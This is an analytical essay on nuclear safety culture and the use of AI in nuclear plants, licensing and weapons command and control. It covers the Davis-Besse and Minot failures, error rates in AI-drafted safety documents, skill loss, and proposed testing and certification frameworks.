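The term "safety culture" came into use after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. In 1991 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency defined it as the characteristics and attitudes that ensure, as an overriding priority, that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The NRC's 2011 policy statement describes it as the values and behaviours that result when leaders and staff commit "to emphasize safety over competing goals".

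The NRC and the industry break safety culture down into traits, some of which bear directly on AI. People with a questioning attitude challenge conditions that everyone else has come to accept. Where people are willing to report problems, a technician who drops a bolt into a pump can admit it without fear of punishment, and someone follows up. Conservative decision-making requires staff to have evidence that an action is safe before they proceed. A plant that adopts an AI tool because nobody has shown it to be dangerous does not meet that requirement.

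Safety culture is different from compliance. A technician who changes a clogged filter and signs the form has complied with the procedure, but one with a questioning attitude also asks why the filter keeps clogging. The NRC's policy statement on safety culture is not an enforceable regulation, and it would be hard to instill that attitude by regulation.

### Davis-Besse and Minot

At Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, workers normally changed the filters on the radiation monitors inside the containment building about once a month. In the years before 2002, they sometimes had to change them every other day because the air contained fine particles of rust.

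In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and eaten the steel away. Only a stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, still held back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. Staff had already seen signs of the leak, including acid deposits on the lid and on the air coolers, and had responded mainly by cleaning. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, concluded in its own investigation that managers had focused on production and done the minimum needed to meet regulatory requirements.

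The regulator also did badly. The NRC had asked plants at risk of such cracks to inspect for them by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse keep running until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general found that it had done so largely to limit the cost to FirstEnergy. An NRC task force concluded that the agency, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up on what they knew from leaks elsewhere.

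In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota were preparing to send cruise missiles without nuclear warheads to a base in Louisiana. Planners had changed which missiles were to go, but the handlers worked from an old schedule and took six that still had their warheads. The handlers and the crew that towed the missiles to the bomber did not make the required checks. The six missiles hung under one wing and unarmed missiles under the other, and the bomber's navigator inspected only the unarmed ones. The bomber stood on the tarmac overnight and then flew to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the mistake.

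A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2008 that the military's attention to its nuclear mission had declined since the Cold War. The procedures at Minot could have caught the error several times, but people had stopped expecting the checks to find anything.

### Can organisations prevent such failures?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. In these systems, small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and the effects spread faster than anyone can stop them. He called these properties interactive complexity and tight coupling, and his leading example was Three Mile Island. On this view, an extra safety device can make the system less safe, because it adds another part that can interact with the others.

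Scott Sagan tested the idea on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In one of his cases, bombers flew near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if headquarters lost contact with the base, their crews could report whether it was still there. In January 1968 one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, headquarters might have suspected a Soviet attack, which is the kind of false alarm the flights were meant to prevent. Sagan later argued that adding people can also backfire, because each may take less care if they assume the others are checking. That is a plausible explanation of what happened at Minot.

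Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, where the work is dangerous but accidents are few. These organisations trained constantly, had people check one another's work, let junior staff stop an operation and rewarded those who admitted mistakes. Their research became known as the high-reliability school.

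The two schools disagree less than they seem to, because La Porte and his colleagues did not claim that good habits could prevent every accident. Serious accidents are so rare that a long safe record could equally well come from a reliable organisation or a lucky one. Davis-Besse and Minot are weak evidence for Perrow's view, because in both cases people had plenty of time to intervene and better habits would have been enough. Sagan's doubts about whether organisations can keep up such habits for decades seem better founded.

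Perrow's argument is most worrying for machine-learning components that act quickly inside a larger system, such as a missile-warning system. The high-reliability research is more useful for judging AI that handles documents, because it identifies habits that the software could strengthen or weaken.

### Sorting defect reports

Nuclear plants collect warnings like the clogged filters through a corrective action programme. Staff file a condition report whenever they find a problem, from a broken office chair to a broken pipe, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*. Experienced colleagues then decide how serious each problem is. The engineering company Jensen Hughes says in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Manual Incident Report Review by 60%* that a single plant generates 10,000 to 20,000 reports a year.

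*Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* calls these programmes "a foundational block of a nuclear safety culture" and advises plants on automating them. The research institute EPRI published the guide in 2022, but Nuclearn, which sells software for this automation, prepared it under contract. The guide is therefore not an independent assessment, though its advice may be good.

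The workload of corrective action programmes is a problem for safety culture as well as budgets. The industry's trade association, NEI, has issued a bulletin on cutting the administration involved, *Reduce Cumulative Impact from the Corrective Action Program*. In February 2021, fuel overheated and was damaged at a government research reactor in Maryland. Gahan (2023), in *NCNR Corrective Action Program Implementation*, writes that the failure of the reactor's earlier programme had taught staff to see it as "at best, a paperwork exercise". Faster sorting of reports could encourage staff to file them if they get an answer sooner, or discourage them if they suspect that nobody reads what they write.

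One supplier's system reportedly processed 87% of more than 38,000 condition reports. The figure probably comes from the supplier's own count, since only the supplier and its customers would have the records, and no public study seems to support it. "Processed" could mean that the software closed a report without human review, or only that it suggested a category. Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk* estimates the time saved at a plant with 40 reports a day, assuming a lower share, about 50%, and 15 minutes per report. On those assumptions, the plant would save about 1,800 hours a year.

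The share of reports that software processes does not measure how many it gets wrong. If the system sorted 87% of 38,000 reports by itself, or about 33,000, it would misdirect many of them even at a low error rate.

| Assumed share misclassified | Reports misdirected |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33 |
| 1% | 331 |
| 5% | 1,653 |

Overrating a trivial problem wastes an engineer's time, but underrating a serious one may hide it. Suppose 1% of the 33,000 reports, about 330, describe something serious. Software that marked every report as minor would be 99% accurate and would miss all 330. If it caught 95% of the serious ones, it would still miss about 17. A buyer should therefore ask what share of the serious reports the software catches, and what share the staff who sort them now catch, since people also misjudge reports.

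A plant could check how often the software misdirects reports with a reasonable amount of staff time. It could draw 3,000 of the software's decisions at random and have experienced staff sort the same reports without seeing its answers. If they found no errors, the plant could be 95% confident that the software misdirects no more than about 1 report in 1,000. At 15 minutes per report, this would take 750 hours, compared with more than 8,000 hours to sort all 33,000 by hand. NRC inspectors also examine samples of a plant's problem reports, but they choose them with risk in mind, so they may pass over a report that the software has wrongly made to look minor.

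Software trained on past decisions may also learn a plant's bad habits. Jensen Hughes draws on data about how employees classified earlier reports. A model trained that way at Davis-Besse would probably have learned that clogged filters were routine, because staff had treated them that way. A program that linked related reports might have helped by showing that rust in the filters, acid on the coolers and deposits on the lid had all appeared in the same period. Linking reports seems a safer first use than closing them, because it gives people more to question without removing anything they already see.

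### A licence chapter in a day

In March 2026 the US Department of Energy announced that AI had produced a 208-page licensing document in one day, a task that would take a team four to six weeks. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) identified the document as chapter 5 of a licence application, though FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* described it as the application itself. Experts had already written a preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor for the department's own approval process, and Everstar's AI tool, Gordian, converted it into the form that the NRC requires.

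Experts also wrote "skill modules", instructions that required the tool to cite its sources and specified what each section had to contain and how the tool should check its own work. An expert then reviewed the draft for accuracy, missing information, consistency and grammar, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026). The reviewer thought the draft was about what one would expect of a "Revision 0", the first version of a document. The one-day figure excludes the time spent on the original analysis, the skill modules and the review. Neither the department's announcement nor Nuclear News gives those hours.

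The tool sometimes confused a parameter's safety limit with its operating range. Suppose a pipe normally runs at 300°C to 320°C and must never exceed 350°C. A draft that gave 350°C as the top of the normal range would remove the safety margin, and the sentence would still look right. This weakness is hard to reconcile with the department's claim that Gordian's output is "computed and verified, not inferred". To its credit, the department disclosed the problem. It also says the tool identified gaps in the source documents, which could be very useful to the people who have to fill them.

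The department also cites a study as showing that AI could cut both drafting time and regulatory review by as much as 50%. The study is a white paper by the National Reactor Innovation Center (NRIC) that sets out a plan for a trial and describes this as a potential saving. The trial, which used a Microsoft tool, has since produced an estimate for drafting but not for regulatory review. Idaho National Laboratory's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) includes a "regulatory acceptance test" in the plan, but the completed case study reports no such test.

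The case study *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the tool's errors more openly than the publicity does. The tool ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and drafted one chapter about a test facility with a hypothetical reactor. It gave the containment building's leak limit as 10,500 cubic centimetres a second, although the design document says 5,500. It described boric acid and emergency cooling systems that belong to other kinds of reactor, and mentioned a power of 600 megawatts for a facility that can host at most 20 megawatts. Safety analysts still estimated that the draft would save about half the time of writing by hand, but nobody timed the work.

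Newer models did better. On one section, the Microsoft tool scored an average of 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for GPT-5.2 and 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Sinha Roy and colleagues quote, as a good example, a passage from Claude's draft that describes a protection system acting on two out of four channels, then lists only three. The design documents may contain the same mismatch, or the fourth channel may be somewhere else. A reviewer with a questioning attitude would still ask about the discrepancy, but the draft received full marks for technical content in an evaluation that did not mention it.

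Faster drafting may also save less time than it first appears. In the slides *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Akshay Dave (2026) of Argonne National Laboratory compares the $500 million and seven years that NuScale's application took with a goal of $10 million and 18 months. Dave also analyses more than 1,200 documents and finds that exchanges of information, such as the NRC's questions and audits, dominate its dealings with applicants. A quick draft would shorten these exchanges only if it prompted fewer questions or helped the applicant to answer them.

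### Is writing the document part of understanding the risk?

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf oppose this use of AI altogether. Their argument in the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) has roughly these premises:

1. Licensing exists so that the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks, and the documents record that understanding.
2. Generative AI makes mistakes, including subtle errors and omissions in convincing text.
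3. Even very small mistakes in licensing can have catastrophic consequences.
4. Reviewers will tend to trust the text, and a review thorough enough to overcome this would probably take longer than writing without AI.
5. Delegating the work weakens personal ownership, accountability and learning, on which safety culture depends.

The AI Now Institute concluded that generative AI is not fit for writing nuclear safety documents. It later asked the federal government to prohibit this use, in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*.

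The first premise has good support from outside the nuclear industry. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger but had become a paperwork exercise, carried out by people who assumed the aircraft was safe. The accident shows that a safety document can look complete and still be of little use if nobody has done the thinking behind it. It also shows that human authorship doesn't guarantee understanding, since no AI was involved.

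In a 2026 experiment published by Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested more directly whether people learn less when AI does the writing. They had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write the code. The study was small and did not involve safety engineers, but it suggests that how people use the tool matters as much as whether they use it.

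Guerra and Khlaaf's second premise is stronger than the evidence they give for it. They cite a test in which leading models answered fewer than half the factual questions correctly, and contrast this with reliability rates of 95 to 99% for nuclear systems. But the models in that test had no documents to consult, and accuracy on general knowledge isn't comparable with the reliability of a shutdown system. The Idaho trial is better evidence, because the tool wrote the wrong leak limit even though its source documents contained the right one.

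The third premise is too strong as a general statement. Most small errors in a long application would harm nobody, because other analyses, tests and layers of protection would still prevent an accident. But some errors pass through several layers, such as a wrong temperature that becomes the standard for every later test, and a reviewer can't always tell beforehand which errors these will be.

On the fourth premise, experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt that reviewers will catch plausible mistakes. Guerra and Khlaaf also cite NASA researchers who found no studies of how automation affects people supervising the writing of safety arguments. The claim about time is less secure because it relies on a study in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower in early 2025, and the tools have improved a great deal since. The Idaho analysts expected to save time, but nobody has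 measured how long it takes to review an AI-written draft well enough to find its errors.

Officials and developers answer that experts remain in charge. The department's principle is that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate", and it wants to move expert labour from drafting to review. Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, said in FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* that staff must learn how to validate and challenge AI output and "when human judgment must prevail". Basia Sall, the agency's data chief, said in FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) that it was adopting AI slowly because going too fast "would actually set us back". Chris Ritter of Idaho National Laboratory described the work with Microsoft as early research into whether generative AI suits licensing at all.

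These replies are sensible, but the promise that experts will validate the output depends on their being able to do so reliably, which is doubtful if the fourth premise is right. The department also plans to have an AI "reviewing agent" check drafts against NRC guidance. The agent should catch missing sections, but it may make the same mistakes as the drafting model. The regulator might make them too, because the NRC's internal chatbot runs on an OpenAI model, as did the drafting tool in the Idaho trial. The chatbot doesn't decide applications, but if applicants and reviewers both relied on similar models, the review would be less independent and therefore less useful.

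The objection is strongest when a model writes the original analysis of what could go wrong. It is weaker in cases like the department's demonstration, where experts had already done that analysis and the tool rearranged it. A ban would forbid both uses. It would also forbid using a model to look for contradictions in a human draft, a check that could make licensing safer. It seems better to require engineers to write the hazard analysis themselves and defend it without the tool's help, and to allow AI for conversion and checking. Regulators could test whether this works by having one team write a document and another correct an AI draft, then questioning both about the plant and counting how many planted errors each had found.

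### Losing skills slowly

Even if every AI-drafted document were correct, people might become less able to write or judge one. In its route map for the British regulator, Adelard warns of a "slow gradual loss of safety skills and capability within the sector", even from AI that poses minimal direct risk to safety, and recommends research into how safety capability drifts over time. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) adds that AI could deskill regulators and researchers as well as operators. Regulators could then become less able to catch a licensee's mistakes at the same time as the licensee's own staff lose their skills.

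These warnings lack direct evidence from nuclear plants, and the best evidence comes from other professions. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using it for other patients. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so other changes may explain the drop. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Their hand-flying held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising instrument failures. If nuclear work is similar, engineers who rely on AI may lose the judgement that safety documents require long before they forget how to fill in the forms.

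Minot shows that an organisation can lose skills without any AI, when its people do a task less often and their leaders pay less attention to it. Nothing went visibly wrong for years, so little prompted a correction. AI could do the same. A junior engineer who sorts condition reports gradually learns which leaks matter. If software does the sorting, the plant may discover only ten years later that few of its staff can make that judgement.

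A tool that finds old incident reports can pass on some of what retiring staff know. But even if AI never replaces anyone, as Lauderdale assured Axios, staff can lose skills they no longer practise.

Plants already preserve rarely used skills by having operators use simulators to rehearse accidents they may never face. They could do the same for the skills needed to work on safety documents. Junior engineers could help the experienced staff sort the 3,000 sample reports by hand, which would train them while the plant measured the software's errors. Engineers could also write one hazard analysis a year without AI and have a colleague challenge it. This would take some of the time the software saves, and a plant under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to drop it.

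## Objections to nuclear caution and its extension to weapons

Having engineers practise without AI takes time, as do backup systems, independent checks and repeated approvals. Critics say that nuclear organisations already spend too much on caution, and that treating AI the same way will slow them down without making anyone safer. Their objections are easier to judge against a definite argument:

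1. Some nuclear failures are catastrophic and can't be undone.
2. Nobody can yet put a trustworthy upper limit on how often a learned component will fail in a working plant or a real crisis.
3. A simpler device can often do the same job, or an independent one can limit the damage.
4. A safety function should therefore not depend on a learned component alone.

This conclusion is much narrower than a ban. A plant could still use AI to search documents, to control a valve within a written limit, or to look for cracks alongside inspectors.

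### Delay and worse equipment

When a nuclear plant opens late or closes early, power companies usually burn more coal or gas, and the pollution kills people. These deaths are as irreversible as those from an accident, but reactor safety cases do not include them. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from air pollution.

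This is a serious objection to slow licensing, but a weaker one to caution about AI. Germany closed whole reactors, so to blame similar deaths on caution about AI, critics would have to show that putting a learned component in a safety function would let plants open sooner or run longer. Developers hope to save most of their time on paperwork, where the argument for caution does not rule out AI.

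Caution can also do harm by keeping worse methods in use. Suppose inspectors find 80% of the cracks in a plant's welds and a machine-learning detector would find 90%. A plant that rejects the detector will miss 20 cracks in every 100 instead of 10. Its managers are unlikely to face blame for that decision, because nobody records the cracks that another tool would have found.

But the plant can use both the detector and the inspectors. If it investigates every crack that either reports, and their errors are independent, it will miss only two cracks in 100. Even if their errors overlap completely, it will miss no more than the detector would miss alone, provided the inspectors stay as careful as before. These figures are a good reason to add the detector, but not to replace the inspectors with it.

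### The standard asked of people

Regulators demand evidence about AI that they have never had about people. The NRC's SPAR-H method for estimating human error starts from a 1 in 100 chance that operators will misdiagnose a problem. Analysts multiply this by five if the operators are tired or otherwise in poor condition, and by five again if they are under extreme stress, so the chance of error is 1 in 4 when both apply. These figures rely heavily on expert judgement, yet analysts use them in plant risk assessments.

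A model doesn't get tired, and a few hundred representative tests without a failure can support a claim that it fails at most 1 time in 100. A critic can fairly ask why the operator is assigned a failure probability from a table while the model, which has been better measured, gets no credit.

I think the model should get some credit, but no more than regulators would give a person. They require automatic shutdown so that a reactor's safety doesn't depend on one operator. A regulator who treated an AI adviser like an operator would accept a modest reliability figure for it and still require something else to catch its mistakes.

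There is also a good reason to be stricter with a model that many plants share than with human operators: copies of the model can make the same mistake on the same day, which tired operators at different plants will rarely do. The charge of a double standard is therefore fair against anyone who demands that AI be perfect or refuses to quantify its reliability, but it doesn't show that a safety function can depend on a learned component alone.

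### Old controls and expensive backups

The case for caution assumes that simpler equipment is often available, but that equipment can be hard to maintain. Many American reactors started up in the 1970s and 1980s with analogue protection systems, whose spare parts have become harder to find. Digital replacements can check themselves for faults and need less manual testing. Yet no American plant switched to a fully digital reactor protection system until Oconee, in South Carolina, did so in 2011.

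Part of the difficulty was a 1993 NRC policy. Applicants had to assess what would happen if one software fault disabled several channels at once, and provide a different means of protection where the plant couldn't cope. The commission didn't allow applicants to use risk estimates to justify other solutions until 2023, when the technology it had originally worried about was 30 years old.

The worry was reasonable, however. In 2006, excessive traffic on a computer network at Browns Ferry in Alabama stopped both pumps that circulate water through one of its reactors, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. Cost also put plant owners off digital upgrades, so regulation doesn't explain all the delay. It is even harder to show that the delay made plants less safe, because well-maintained old analogue systems can remain reliable.

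*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) describes a clearer British example of the cost. Hinkley Point C adopted a French reactor design with two computerised protection systems, and its designers added a third system without computers to meet British expectations. The third system took over a decade to design, needed 76 more equipment cabinets for each reactor and doubled the size of the control panels in the main control room. With the extra cooling equipment, it also added two floors to the buildings that house the safety systems. The project's cost rose by hundreds of millions of pounds.

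Whether that was too much depends on how often the two computerised systems would fail together. Suppose a reactor needs its protection system once a year for 60 years, and each failure to shut down would cost £100 billion. If the two systems fail together once in 10,000 demands, a nearly perfect third system prevents an expected loss of £600 million. If they fail together once in a million demands, it prevents an expected loss of only £6 million. Nobody has measured that rate, so engineers who disagree about whether the third system is worth the money can't settle the question.

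### What the British review found

The economist John Fingleton led the taskforce that produced the review. The prime minister had asked the taskforce to find ways to build civil and defence nuclear projects faster and more cheaply without compromising safety. It concluded that Britain has become the most expensive place in the world to build such projects, partly because the system punishes failure but can't reward success.

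Its best evidence of excessive caution concerns radiation. ONR calls a yearly risk of death of one in a million "broadly acceptable" for a member of the public. The standard model assumes a 5% chance of fatal cancer for each sievert of radiation, so the corresponding dose is:

0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. Defenders of the 0.02 millisievert figure reply that inspectors use it only to decide when to stop asking for improvements. Fingleton answers that companies and regulators both treat it as a target. In one case, designers added expensive filters to a reactor's ventilation to prevent a dose of one ten-thousandth of the legal limit.

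The review has weaknesses as evidence. To let people speak freely, the taskforce did not cite the consultation responses or the evidence behind its case studies, so readers can't check them. Under its remit, the taskforce also took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. The French plant that served as the model for Hinkley Point C also had huge overruns, although it didn't have the third protection system.

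The radiation example also doesn't show that engineers are too cautious about AI, because the risk from radiation is better measured. Scientists disagree about the effects of very small doses, but plant operators can measure the doses their workers receive and estimate those outside the fence. They can therefore show that a further reduction in dose would achieve almost nothing. Nobody can do the same for a learned component whose failure rate in service is unknown.

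The review shows how caution can go further than its justification. One company told the taskforce that it had rejected a modular manufacturing method, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator wouldn't like it. The regulator said that nobody had asked it about the method. The same could easily happen with AI. If a rule forbids relying on a learned component alone, companies could stop proposing learned components at all, and the regulator would have no record of refusals to reveal the problem.

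Fingleton's review found the industry slow to adopt digital controls and AI, and in some cases "actively resistant". It estimates that an AI vision system for hazardous clean-up work, partly developed at the Sellafield site, could save more than £100 million. That saving is a forecast, but the four-step argument would allow this use of AI. The review also praises ONR for trying out such tools with companies in a controlled setting, which seems a better remedy for slow adoption than weaker standards of proof.

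### The American licensing overhaul

The United States has gone further with Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a reactor licence and directs it to revise its regulations wholesale. By late November 2026 the agency had completed several of the changes.

| Change | Latest reported step |
|---|---|
| Optional new licensing route for reactors, called Part 53 | Final rule, March 2026 |
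| Reuse of test data from Energy and Defense Department reactors | Final rule, October 2026 |
| Deadlines for hearings in disputed licence cases | Final rule, for cases announced from 3 December 2026 |
| Guidance for designs that those departments have authorised | In effect since 23 November 2026, voluntary |
| Narrower role for the NRC's safety advisory committee | Due on 1 February 2027, unless significant objections arrive by 17 December |
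| End of the duty to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" | Proposal, July 2026 |
| Wider revision of reactor licensing, 553 pages long | Proposal, July 2026 |

Supporters see the overhaul as removing waste. Joe Dominguez, the head of Constellation, said at the signing that the industry was "answering silly questions, not the important ones", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Disputed hearings could take years. The new limits are 18, 12 or six months, depending on the complexity of the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Companies that reuse government test data must still meet every NRC requirement and identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial plant that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's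 *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. In response to some objections, the agency dropped a plan to restrict representation by people who aren't lawyers, and another that would have made opponents argue their whole case before the agency agreed to hear it, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

Critics fear that the overhaul will weaken independent review. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that opponents of the test-data rule warned in comments that some of the data could be classified and that military reactors may have different risk thresholds. The sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and energy agencies from Oregon and New York. The NRC is also losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were "the very senior,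 most experienced folks", and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. In June 2025 Trump dismissed another commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause. The advisory committee would lose a means of giving early warning, its power to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The NRC expects this change to save only a small amount, less than $400,000 a year.

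The radiation proposal is the most divisive. For 50 years American facilities have had to keep doses as far below the legal limits as they reasonably could. The NRC would drop that duty but keep the limits, and would require more protection as doses approach them. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that "we're just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). Opponents can answer that a company with no duty to go below a limit has less reason to do so.

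Most of these changes are too new to show who is right, and none of them establishes how to prove that a learned component is reliable. Part 53 may make that harder. Campbell (2026) writes in *Navigating Nuclear* that the rule makes numerical risk assessment central to deciding which equipment matters most for safety, whereas the older rules use it mainly as a supplement. An applicant who wants to include a learned component in such an assessment needs a failure probability for it, and there is no accepted way to obtain one.

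Deadlines could also lead a reviewer with 18 months and few experienced colleagues to accept thin evidence about an unfamiliar AI system, or to reject a good system for lack of time to understand it. But the test-data rule sets a useful precedent, because an applicant who has to explain how a commercial plant differs from a test reactor must address distribution shift. A learned controller that worked on a small military reactor would need the same analysis before anyone trusted it on a large one.

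### What carries over to weapons

A mistaken nuclear launch could be worse than any reactor accident, and there is no wartime record from which to measure a component's failure rate. In these respects, the case for caution is stronger for weapons than for power plants. But the safeguards that make caution workable at a plant are only partly available for weapons.

| Safeguard | Civil plants | Weapons and NC3 |
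|---|---|---|
| Grading uses by consequence and autonomy | Regulators have published a non-binding scheme | Could carry over |
| Independent layers | Can often stop the AI from causing harm | Two types of sensor can reduce false alarms, but may miss more attacks |
| Configuration control | A changed component needs a new assessment | The US Air Force already requires this for software that handles critical signals |
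| Safe state | Shut down and keep cooling the fuel | None for missile warning |
| Published evidence | Much of it is public | Very little is public |
| Outside regulator | Can refuse permission to run | None for NC3 |

The most important objection to extending this caution to weapons is that a warning system has no safe state. If a regulator rejects an AI controller, the plant can use its old controller or shut down, but a warning system whose general rejects an AI classifier has to keep running with whatever errors it already has. Rejecting the classifier therefore carries its own risk of a false alarm or a missed attack, and someone has to compare that risk with the risk of using it.

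The result of that comparison depends on how the AI is used. A country with submarines that can survive an attack loses little by refusing to let a machine order a launch, because its leaders can retaliate later. It could lose more by refusing a classifier that flags doubtful signals while officers still see the original reports. The four-step argument rules out relying on the classifier alone, but it gives no reason to use only a worse detector when the two could run side by side.

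Secrecy makes the comparison harder to trust, because only people inside government can find its mistakes, and some of them want the new system. This is a reason to make internal reviewers more independent than civil plants need theirs to be, since no outsider can catch what they miss.

British examples show that the boundary between civil and military nuclear regulation can change. Fingleton recommends merging the Ministry of Defence's nuclear safety regulator into ONR, which would put more defence work under a regulator outside the ministry. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes British warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility. These examples concern factories, submarines and bases, where civil methods fit fairly well. They are much less useful for missile warning, where the hazard is a wrong decision.

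### A proposed framework for testing AI

Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, but the policy gives officials no way to decide whether a particular system would do so.

To fill that gap, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, proposes a common set of tests written by two Pentagon policy offices, Strategic Command, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply the tests. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements and trade-offs for the arsenal but has no members who specialise in AI.

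The tests would cover three risks:

- **False output.** Testers would measure how often a model invents information, using data like those it would meet in service.
- **Human reliance.** Operators would use the system in conditions close to real ones, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure.
- **Attack.** Specialists would try to corrupt or deceive the system and watch how its operators respond.

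The test of operators is the most valuable part because it could measure whether an officer would notice a machine's error, which promises of human control don't establish. The testers should also run the same exercises without AI, since an officer who catches 60% of planted errors might still make more mistakes with AI than without it.

The memo's proposal is weaker on what happens after testing. It sets no pass mark, so a command could complete every test, record alarming results and still install the system. It gives a leading role to Strategic Command, which would use the system, whereas the Air Force requires independent reviewers for software that handles critical signals. It also doesn't require a new assessment when a supplier changes the model.

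The memo's list of risks fits language models, which can invent facts, better than missile-warning classifiers, which can miss a launch or mistake sunlight for one. Testers would need to measure both error rates and allow for how rare real attacks are. The memo describes its list as incomplete, so these measurements could be added without changing the basic design.

### Hays's case for AI in NC3

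Peter Hays, a former Pentagon space policy adviser, makes a fuller case for using AI. The United States is replacing old analogue equipment in NC3 with digital systems, and Hays (2026) argues in *On the Precipice* that this modernisation must include AI to succeed. Enemies have faster missiles and ways to attack satellites. Software could help distinguish missiles from space debris and reflected sunlight, reroute messages around a damaged network, and work out which forces had survived an attack. Hays points out that warning satellites were already recognising the heat of missiles automatically by the 1970s.

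Strategic Command is already developing decision tools that use AI under human leadership, according to General Cotton's October 2024 speech on its website. But Hays writes that the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI at the critical points of nuclear decision-making.

Hays is more cautious than his starting point might suggest. He puts resilience ahead of speed and cites the *USS Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a warning about rushed decisions. His case is quite strong if planners use the minutes AI saves to give the president more time to decide, but not if they use them to launch sooner.

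He also sorts uses of AI by risk. He rates automated assessments that drive a launch on warning as high risk, automatic rerouting of messages as medium, and equipment maintenance and monitoring as low. Rating rerouting as medium risk is perceptive, because a network that rerouted messages around a damaged command post might also cut out someone who should take part in the decision.

The low rating for monitoring is harder to accept. Suppose software reports that a radar is healthy when it has lost half its range. The fault remains hidden until an attack, when officers take the lack of detections as evidence that no missiles are coming. Adelard's method raises the rating of failures that are hard to notice, so monitoring would rank among the most serious uses. It deserves a low rating only if crews keep testing the radar in other ways.

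Hays's most original proposal is to build three independent AI systems. One would run every day, and the other two would stay isolated until a crisis, when officers would compare all three. If the answers differed, the officers would know not to trust any single one. If each system is wrong once in 100 cases and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a million cases. But if half of each system's errors come from causes that all three share, they will all be wrong together about once in 200 cases.

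The second figure may be more accurate, because language models from different companies often make the same mistakes and no developer has data from a nuclear war. Disagreement between the systems would still be useful, but officers should treat agreement as weak evidence. The isolated systems would also have been used the least in real operations, and officers would have to interpret two extra answers when they had the least time. It might be better to run all three every day and record how often they disagree.

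Hays's proposal for a national certification authority is stronger. The authority would set minimum standards for any AI meant for NC3, oversee independent tests, and require a new certificate when the model or its surroundings changed materially. Hays wants it to have legal powers and to draw on civilian experts as well as the military and intelligence agencies. This would address two weaknesses of the Federation's framework, because someone other than the user could reject a system and an update could trigger a new assessment. But the authority would still be part of the same government as the system's users, so its value would depend on whether its leaders could say no to a powerful military command without losing their jobs.

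A certificate would also cover only systems labelled as part of NC3. Shanahan's concern about AI elsewhere would remain, since an analyst's uncertified chatbot could shape a report that reaches the president. The authority would need the power to ask where a warning came from, and the agencies that supply intelligence would need to keep good enough records to be able to answer.
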